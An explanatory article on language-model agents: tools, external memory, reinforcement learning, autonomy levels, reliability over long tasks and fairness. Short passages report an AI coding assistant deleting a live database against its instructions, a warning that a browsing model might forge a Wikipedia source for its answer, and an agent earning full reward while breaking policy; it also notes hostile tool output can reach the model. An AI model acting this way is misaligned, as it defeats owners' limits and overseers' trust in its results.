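# Memory, reinforcement learning and tool use in language model agents: how each adds autonomy, and the risks and unfairness each brings

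## What a language model agent is and what makes it autonomous

A language model agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions. The model picks an action, the surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. These agents write code, search the web, answer customers and buy things. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines them as models that reason, act and interact. Tools, memory outside the model and reinforcement learning turned programs that only produced text into agents that can work for long stretches with nobody watching. Each also created new ways for agents to do harm or treat people unequally.

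The language model at the centre of an agent takes text and produces a likely continuation. What it has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first on a huge collection of text and then on examples of instructions and good answers. Ordinary use doesn't change them. Examples in a prompt can change how the model answers, but, as Plaat and colleagues point out, they don't change its parameters, so the effect ends when the prompt is removed. Any other information the model needs for a task has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take into account at once.

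### One task, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a Friday flight from Seattle to Boston for under 400 dollars, including a checked bag. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, puts this request in the context window with a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the flight-search tool and gives the cities and date. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window. Nine of the twelve flights found cost too much. The model looks up the baggage rules for the other three, because a 40-dollar bag fee would put a 380-dollar fare over budget, and chooses a 350-dollar fare that includes the bag. It then calls the booking tool, reads the confirmation and writes a message to the traveller, which ends the loop. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced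 Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe the same cycle in general terms: the model receives input and produces an action, and the tool's output returns as new input.

Without tools, the model can still write a convincing paragraph about flights to Boston, with a flight number and a price. But it produces these details from patterns in old training text, and it cannot book a seat.

Removing memory causes problems more slowly. Screenshots take up a lot of room, so the harness of an agent that operates a computer through its screen often keeps only the latest ones. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept 20, in tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. With that limit, the agent can lose the page with the baggage rules before it pays. When the session ends, it loses everything, so next month it has to ask again whether the traveller minds a stopover.

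Training for long tasks gives a model practice at finishing them and corrects its mistakes. A model that has only learned to continue text has been trained on many accounts of people booking flights, but it has never had to finish a booking or been corrected for paying before checking the bag fee.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that correction. In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. An action may be a sentence to the traveller or a tool call. One complete attempt, from the request to the final message, is a rollout, and the reward is a number that scores it. Training runs many rollouts and shifts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with earlier RL for chatbots,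 where a rollout was a single step in which the model answered a prompt and received a score. An agent's rollout has many steps, and the policy has to maximise the expected sum of rewards over all of them, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)]$, where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, a test for agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a reservation database. The reward is 1 if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. If a forty-step rollout scores 0, there is no way to tell from the reward which step was wrong, and this is a large part of why long tasks are hard to learn.

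### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent that can book a flight may still lack permission to do so. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil compare such an agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs sign-off. They rate agents on two five-point scales, one for capability and one for the autonomy the organisation allows, and the capability rating limits how high the autonomy rating can go. A highly capable agent may be allowed far less autonomy than that limit if its mistakes would be hard to undo. For example, commands to a chemical plant cannot be reversed by restoring an earlier version, as a coding agent's changes can.

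Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy purely as a design decision about how far the agent should work without its user. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The flight agent could work at any of these levels with the same model and tools. An operator runs the search and asks the agent to summarise the fares. An approver hears nothing until the agent asks whether to pay 350 dollars, and an observer learns about the trip from the confirmation email.

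That definition works well for a developer choosing settings. It is less useful for judging how much agents get done alone, because an agent with full permission but poor skills will fail at its tasks without supervision. In the practical sense, autonomy is how much an agent does, and for how long, without a person directing or approving its steps. This requires both capability and permission. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an agent can gain autonomy only if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker.

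A limit on what an agent may do can be built into the software or written in the agent's instructions. In the airline test of Yao and colleagues, the booking software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the rule about free bags exists only in a policy document that the agent has to apply correctly. An agent can break a written limit, as when an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Yao and colleagues concede that an agent in their test could also violate the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still receive a reward of 1.

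### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

Permission to work unattended is worth little if the agent cannot get to the end. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the simplest possible model, in which every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. The chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. At 99.9%, they succeed 90% of the time. One can also fix the success rate $s$ and solve for the length of the task:

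$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

By this calculation, an agent has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, hardly visible on a test of single steps, makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly. Measured time horizons have also grown quickly.

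The weakest part of this model is its assumption that every error is fatal. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs, mostly by models from 2025. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport, SEA, into the browser's address bar. It recognised the mistake one step later and, three steps after that, reopened the airline's site and carried on. Across all the runs, agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without help. They repaired 54.8% of errors on general computer tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, and the median repair took two or three steps. Newer models did better. On the computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

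If agents repaired errors at random and without using extra resources, a repair rate of 54.8% would raise the 37% success rate in the example above to 64%. The recorded runs suggest a smaller benefit. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was no better than repairing none, so the simple model is roughly right about unrepaired errors.

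Hu and colleagues looked only at runs that had failed. They restored the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 completed the task from 21.7% of these points and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. These figures should be lower than Duan's, since the sample consists of errors that the agent had missed the first time. At 25 steps, the screenshot of the mistake had left the context window, and none of the six models recovered in any of 180 attempts. At shorter distances, extra training on clean, successful runs left the recovery rate of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at 0.35%, while training on examples of repair raised it by about ten percentage points.

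The value of $p$ is not constant either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum, one word per turn, so the task required no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of the best one in that experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, later accuracy fell further, so earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect. However, in four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, doubled the number of steps in the request, and accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell every time. The longer lists that came with the longer tasks accounted for the largest part of the drop.

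It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a realistic task. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant, so that each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. In February 2026 Ord dropped the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found a falling risk for every model. Zhao replied that curves of success against task length cannot establish this. Suppose that an agent has 99.9% reliability per step on half of its tasks and 97% on the other half. Over the first hundred steps 52% of all runs fail, but over the next hundred only 14% of the remaining runs do. The risk seems to fall because most runs on the hard tasks fail early, although it stays constant within each task. Running the same task several times helps to distinguish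 this effect from a real fall in risk, but only under further assumptions.

### Two ways to count success

Repeated runs also show the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time, which a single success rate does not show. If an agent succeeds at a task in 70% of its runs and tries three times, the chance that at least one run succeeds is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97%. Researchers call this pass@3. The chance that all three succeed is $0.7^3$, or 34%. This is pass^3, a measure introduced by Yao and colleagues. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more useful for the traveller, who cannot book three flights and keep the best.

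In 2024 the model GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in *τ-bench* on a single try, but only about 25% on all of eight tries. If it had had the same 61% chance of completing every task, it would have completed about 2% on all eight. The agent must therefore have handled some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, which makes it more useful to anyone who can find out in advance which tasks it handles reliably. Single-try scores have since risen. On 20 November 2026, the top score for the airline tasks of a later version was 80.0% on the leaderboard on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that reliability had improved far more slowly than accuracy. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its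 output, and still be unacceptable when it works on its own.

### Two kinds of fairness

An average success rate does not show whose bookings go wrong or which airline gets the sale. Equal treatment of people means that two travellers who make the same request get equally good results if they differ only by a group such as gender, ethnicity or age. A researcher can test this by changing only a name or a personal detail in the agent's memory and comparing the fares, options and refusals. Yao and colleagues want an airline agent to behave consistently across different kinds of users with the same request, which is close to equal treatment.

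Under equal treatment of providers, two airlines that offer the same route at the same time and price, with the same baggage terms, should have the same chance of getting the booking, regardless of brand or position in the list. The agent has to pick one airline each time, so equal treatment can only be seen over many bookings, as a roughly even split.

Chance alone can often make an agent look unfair. An agent with a 70% success rate for everyone will still succeed for one of two identical travellers and fail the other in 42% of cases, so a single bad outcome does not show that the agent is biased. An agent can also treat providers unfairly even when it treats its users fairly. If it always books the first of two identical flights, every traveller does equally well, but the second airline gets no bookings from the agent.

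## Tools give models a way to act (2021–2024)

In December 2021, researchers at OpenAI connected its language model GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. Earlier question-answering systems had fetched documents for the model automatically, but *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) let the model choose each step. The model received a short summary with the question and the visible part of the current page, and had to reply with one command from a fixed list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary. When browsing ended, the model composed an answer from the passages it had quoted.

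GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so it had to learn them. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also had people compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the Reddit forum that supplied the questions 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Judges preferred its answers to those from imitation alone 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64.

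Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from live web access very low because the browser could only search and follow links. They warned that a model that could also fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior.

### Reasoning between actions

All those demonstrations taught GPT-3 to use a single tool. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used one to six examples per task and did not change the model's weights. They put the examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and it continued in the same format. The format mixes actions and their results with "thoughts". A thought is text that changes nothing outside the model but stays in the context window, where it can guide the next action.

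In one of the handwritten examples, the question is who Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The first thought is that only Milhouse's page matters, and the first action is `Search[Milhouse]`. The opening sentences from Wikipedia describe the character but don't explain his name. The second thought is therefore to look for "named after", and `Lookup[named after]` finds a sentence tracing the name to President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The last action is `Finish[Richard Nixon]`. The same example without thoughts has the same three actions but gives no reason for moving from one to the next.

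The thoughts helped most in tasks with many steps. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, ReAct completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts, and 57% on average across all six. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, and an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each type of task reached 37%. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30% for the same model without thoughts and about 60% for human experts.

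ReAct answered 27.4% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, against 29.4% when the model reasoned without looking anything up. In the samples of wrong answers that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors and often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

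Researchers dispute why the method works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance in tasks such as ALFWorld to examples that closely resemble the test task, not to alternating thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the results. Similar examples can't fully explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because the prompts without thoughts used the same games. But relying on them does explain why ReAct was fragile, since someone had to write a suitable example for each kind of task.

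In 2023 researchers began training models to use tools instead of prompting them to do so. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, attribute the change to the delay and cost of repeated prompting and to how easily long runs broke down. Agents still alternate between reasoning and action.

### Toolformer learns from its own calls

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a language model create its own training examples. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. For each tool, a handful of human-written examples was enough to start the process:

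1. The model reads ordinary web text and proposes tool calls at places where they might help. In a sentence that gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, it inserts a question about the river's length just before the number.
2. Software runs every proposed call. The question about the Nile returns "6,853 km".
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the text that follows sufficiently easier to predict.
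4. The model trains on the original text with the remaining calls and results inserted.

The filter uses the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the words that actually come next. A lower loss means a better prediction. Only the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) count, and the nearest ones count most. Let $L^+$ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let $L^-$ be the loss with no call at all or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The filter keeps the call if

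$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen for each tool. Including the call without its result in the comparison matters because a question can itself be a hint. A question about length, for example, suggests that a number comes next.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only one word counts. The model gives the correct number a probability of 5% without a call, 8% with only the call's question, and 60% when the answer is included. Then $L^- = -\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$ and $L^+ = -\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$. The difference is about 2.0, so the call passes a threshold of 1.

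The real Nile call scored 2.08. In a medical text, a calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, even though the 23 was a percentage, scored −0.02. The filter can still keep irrelevant calls, because it only measures how much a call helps the model predict the text that follows. On a web page that urged readers to "catch this fast train to success", the model searched Wikipedia and got a passage about a 1971 pop single called "Fast Train". The call scored 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

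After training, the model writes text as usual until it produces a symbol that marks where a tool's result should go. The software then pauses the model, runs the tool call and inserts the result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests, with the much larger GPT-3 for comparison.

| Test | Toolformer, calls switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
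|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

A calculator made up for Toolformer being 25 times smaller than the model it was compared with, but a basic search engine did not. Schick and colleagues attribute the shortfall on TriviaQA partly to the search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a poor query. Toolformer also could not use the output of one tool as the input of another, because the training process had generated each call independently. The flight agent would need to chain calls in this way to look up the baggage rules for the fares it found.

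### From tool description to returned text

By mid-2023, ChatGPT had a feature called function calling, which didn't require a model to know its tools in advance. The developer describes each tool when the model is used. For the flight agent, the description might contain the name `search_flights`, a sentence about what the tool does, and a list of the information it needs: two airport codes and a date. The tool call might then look like this:

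`{"name": "search_flights", "arguments": {"from": "SEA", "to": "BOS", "date": "2026-12-11"}}`

The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. It then sends the request to the airline's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs use the airline's service. The model has only written text, so the harness can refuse the request or ask the traveller to approve it before sending it. The reply returns as text in the same context window as the traveller's instructions, so any hostile content in it can reach the model.

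Models still had to learn how to make a series of such calls. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and had ChatGPT invent tasks for them and search for solutions. They then trained a small open model, LLaMA-2 7B, on 126,486 solved tasks. The trained model completed 66.7% of the test tasks, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4. Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models trained for general conversation, completed none. ChatGPT also graded the attempts, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched human graders' decisions 87.1% of the time.

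These scores depend on a change to ReAct's method. A ReAct run follows a single path, so one bad call can ruin every step after it. Qin and colleagues let the model abandon a path, return to an earlier point and try something else. In a preliminary test, this raised ChatGPT's success rate from 35.3% to 63.8%. Rerunning ReAct from the start until the total cost was the same raised it to only 44.5%. Going back is harmless after a weather lookup, but it does not undo a ticket purchase.

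The model's context window held 8,192 tokens, too few for descriptions of 16,464 APIs. Qin and colleagues therefore trained a retriever, a small separate model that turns the user's request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training brings the embedding of a request close to those of the APIs that can help with it. The retriever then selects the five APIs closest to the request, and the main model receives only those. The success rate was 67.3% with this short list and 66.7% when the model received the APIs the task had been written for. Qin and colleagues explain that the retriever sometimes found a better API than the intended one. The difference is too small to prove an improvement, but narrowing thousands of tools to five evidently did little harm. However, a provider left off the short list cannot be chosen, however good its service, so this selection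 step can introduce bias.

Training on solved tasks teaches a model to copy sequences of tool calls but gives it little practice at exploring or recovering from errors. According to Hu, Zhong and colleagues, researchers increasingly used reinforcement learning to provide that practice from 2024 onward.

### Using a computer through its screen

A function call needs an API, but many programs have only a screen made for people. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could work with such programs. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the model interprets screenshots and produces commands to move the mouse, click and type. Willison (2024) explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that the developer, not Anthropic, supplies the computer and sends the model pictures of its screen. The developer's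 software performs each click and sends back a new screenshot, so the loop is the same as for any other tool.

To click a button, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to work out how many pixels to move the cursor, and Anthropic spent a lot of time training it to count them, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model can use your computer*. The first results were poor. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the model completed 14.9% of them using screenshots alone and 22.0% when allowed more steps, according to PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta*. The next-best system scored 7.8%.

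Later models have scored much higher than this version. gentic.news' *Claude Computer Use Preview* reports its score as 31.3% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised form of the test. By April 2026 the best score was 80.4%, from H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B, above the human experts' 72.4%.

### A common way to connect tools

Where services did have APIs, developers had to connect each one to each application separately, so ten applications and fifty services could require 500 connections. On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard to replace these connections. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* introduces it as a single protocol for linking AI systems to data sources. With MCP, each service needs one program called a server and each application needs one called a client, so the same ten applications and fifty services need 60 programs.

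*Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes how a server presents a list of its tools, which the model can then call. The model still uses function calling to request a tool from the harness, and the harness uses MCP to reach the service behind that tool. A user can therefore add a new server without waiting for the application's developer to write code for it.

By February 2026, MCP was "rapidly becoming the standard interface" between language models and tools, according to *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists eight earlier benchmarks for agents that use MCP and introduces another, with 1,000 tasks and 36 real servers, including ones for GitHub, Slack, Notion and Google Maps. Each task requires three to six tool calls, usually to more than one server. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools, some plausible but unnecessary, and the request doesn't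 specify which to use.

One task requires the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising and the date and location of the user's most successful advertising campaign. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper, but looked for the campaign in the wrong data source and reported that the information did not exist. GPT-5 found the campaign records in Notion and identified three campaigns tied for first place. An answer must earn at least 75% of the available points for correct facts to pass.

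Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 62.3%, when the benchmark appeared. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, changed the test conditions and the grading in April 2026, which raised the same model's score to 69.8%. Under the new rules, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on 25 October 2026 with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Scale AI had earlier analyzed failures across all models and found that the most common problem was not calling any tool, which happened in 36% of failed tasks.

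These scores measure how well agents find and combine information. Only the final answer counts, so an agent can pass even if it made needless or careless calls. High scores also don't carry over to every test of agents. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 passed 83.3% of the tasks in MCP-Atlas, but only 22.8% of those it answered itself in Agents' Last Exam.

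## Memory is kept outside the model (2023–2025)

An agent that only has tools doesn't remember the traveller from one booking to the next. In 2023, several research groups therefore stored information in lists, files and databases outside the model, and copied the parts needed for a task back into the context window.

### Why a longer context window is not enough

The first version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, enough for roughly 140 short messages. Some models now have windows of one or two million tokens. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives three reasons why agents still need a separate memory. Models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. Rereading a user's entire history on every turn is slow and expensive. Having more of the history also doesn't resolve contradictions. If a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon,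 the history contains both addresses, and the agent still has to determine which one is current.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about a user's past chats for *LongMemEval* and measured how much irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 87.0% correctly when given only the chats that contained the answer, but 60.6% when given the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

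Memory requires more than reading long texts perfectly. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that long-context tests give the model a text and measure a single pass over it. An agent with persistent memory also has to choose what to write down, often before anyone knows what will matter, and find it again later.

### Choosing which memories to use

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town in which ChatGPT controls 25 characters. The software records what each character does and sees in a list called the memory stream. One entry might record that the refrigerator is empty. The full list doesn't fit in the context window, so the software scores every memory against the current situation:

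$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new memory, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to that of the current situation. The software rescales each of the three so that its lowest value across all memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. All three weights $\alpha$ are 1, and the memories with the highest scores go into the prompt.

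Suppose a character named Maria has to choose a birthday present for her acquaintance Wolfgang. One of her memories is of a conversation 40 hours ago about the music he composes, and another is of an empty refrigerator an hour ago. Her oldest memory is 48 hours old, and her newest has just been added. Her importance ratings run from 1 to 10, and the similarities from 0.60 to 0.90.

| | Conversation about music | Empty refrigerator |
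|---|---|---|
| Recency, before and after rescaling | 0.82 → 0.15 | 0.995 → 0.98 |
| Importance | 6 → 0.56 | 2 → 0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.63 → 0.10 |
| Score | 1.61 | 1.19 |

The conversation scores higher although it is much older. Rescaling stretches the recency gap between the two memories from 0.18 to 0.83, which gives recency more influence than the slow decay suggests. Each retrieval also restarts a memory's decay, so memories that the software uses often remain easy to find.

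Two or three times a game day, the software also had the model write reflections. The model read the last 100 entries, proposed three questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each, and wrote down general conclusions. These went into the memory stream with references to the supporting entries. Without reflections, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang liked, despite their many meetings, but with them she suggested books or software for composing music.

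To test each part, the researchers interviewed the characters, had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into ratings like those used for chess players. The full design scored 29.89. Removing reflections lowered the score to 26.88, and also removing the characters' stored daily plans lowered it to 25.64. With no memory at all, the score was 21.21, not significantly different from the 22.95 for crowdworkers who answered in character. Believable answers could still be false. One character, Isabella, correctly recalled that a neighbour was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.

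### Saving lessons and programs

Agents can also store what they learn from failure. In Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), an agent attempts a task, and if a check shows that it failed, the model writes a short lesson. The lesson goes into the prompt for the next attempt, and the model's weights stay the same.

One task in the household game ALFWorld was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the agent found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to turn one on. After the attempt failed, the model wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there first next time. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

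Reflexion completed 130 of 134 games with up to 12 rounds of retries. But the agent returned to the same rooms each time, so its notes could give an object's location. The result shows that notes help an agent retry a task, but not that they help with a new one.

For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests, ran its code against them and drew a lesson from any failures. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the model's tests. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 68% with tests and lessons, 60% with tests alone and 52% with lessons alone. The score fell with lessons alone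 because the model had no way to tell when its code was already right and introduced errors by changing it.

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft and saved working programs instead of lessons. For a task such as making a stone shovel, GPT-4 wrote a program, ran it in the game and revised it using the error messages. A second copy of GPT-4 then checked whether the shovel existed. If it did, the agent saved the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each new task, the software retrieved the five programs with the closest descriptions, and GPT-4 could use them as parts of a longer program.

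Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and four new tasks. With its library, it completed each task in all three runs, after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs but needed 26 to 36 rounds. The saved programs therefore helped with new tasks, mainly by reducing the number of rounds needed.

### Moving text between the window and storage

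In these three designs, the surrounding software determined which memories went into the prompt. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave much of this work to the model. It treated the context window like a computer's main memory and outside storage like its disk, and the model used function calls to move text between them.

Suppose that the traveller mentions early in a long chat that they always want an aisle seat:

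1. The message joins a queue in the context window, and the software saves a copy in a database.
2. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning. The model can now copy the seat preference to a small block of notes that stays in the window.
3. When the window is full, the software removes about half of the queued messages and replaces them with a summary.
4. If the model later needs the exact wording, it searches the database, and the software puts the matching messages back in the queue.

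In a test of recall from five earlier chat sessions, GPT-4 answered 32.1% of questions correctly without MemGPT and 92.5% with it. The comparison favoured MemGPT because GPT-4 alone saw only a summary of the conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. Each session had about a dozen messages, so by Packer and colleagues' estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five would have fit in GPT-4's context window. The experiment shows that searching the full text works better than relying on a summary, but it did not compare searching with reading the full text.

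### Writing, consolidating, retrieving and deleting

Later systems apply these ideas continuously. They store new information, consolidate it with what is already there, retrieve it when a task requires it, and delete what is out of date. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used system of this kind. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages alongside a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software looks up the ten most similar memories. The model then adds the fact as a new memory, updates an old one, deletes one that the fact contradicts, or changes nothing. Some newer systems use reinforcement learning to train the model to make this choice.

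When the user moves to Lisbon, Mem0 can delete the memory of Berlin. This keeps storage small, but the system can no longer tell where the user lived in February. Zep, a competing system, keeps the old memory and records when it stopped being true. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, add that any detail Mem0 fails to extract is lost for good, because the system doesn't search the original conversations. The model can also invent a fact when writing to memory, and that fact may stay in storage indefinitely. Even so, *EvalMem* (2026) traced the failures of several memory systems to stages of the cycle and found that retrieval was the most common source.

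Chhikara and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Mem0, tested it on LoCoMo, a set of ten conversations that average 26,000 tokens. Mem0 answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, while the same model given the whole conversation answered 72.9%. Mem0 was faster, giving 95% of its answers within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the full conversation.

### Scores for long-term recall

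LongMemEval, the test by Wu and colleagues, covers five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several chats, reasoning about dates, noticing when a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The user often reveals a fact in passing, for example by asking about insurance for a new car. In August 2024, human annotators asked ChatGPT 97 of the questions with its memory feature on, using only three to six chats per question. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o had the same chats in its context window. ChatGPT's memory tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

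Two years later, Zhu and Wu's system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval; the previous best was 94.9%. Such scores are hard to compare because each team chooses its own model and settings. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested several memory systems with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mem0 scored 59.4% and the paper's own system, StateMem, scored 65.6%. The model scored 66.6% with the whole history in its context window, so neither system improved accuracy on a history of this length.

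The amount of text a system retrieves can also determine how it ranks. Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on questions about research papers. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, came first, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When all the systems returned about 30,000 characters, Graphiti scored 5.27 out of 10, and an ordinary search over pieces of the original papers scored 7.25.

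### Memory in products

ChatGPT already had memory in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added persistent memory that users can import and export. According to Sheverev and colleagues, some products use memory automatically, while others load it only through tool calls that the user can see.

Many agents now keep their memory in ordinary text files. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window, as Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains. The harness then loads instructions that the user has written in `CLAUDE.md` files, such as rules for formatting code, and notes that Claude has written about the user's corrections and preferences. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes.

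OpenClaw, a personal agent, also uses plain files. According to its documentation, `USER.md` holds the user's preferences and relationships, `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file holds each day's notes. A new session begins with the first two files and the notes from today and yesterday. For the flight agent, one line in `USER.md` about aisle seats would be enough.

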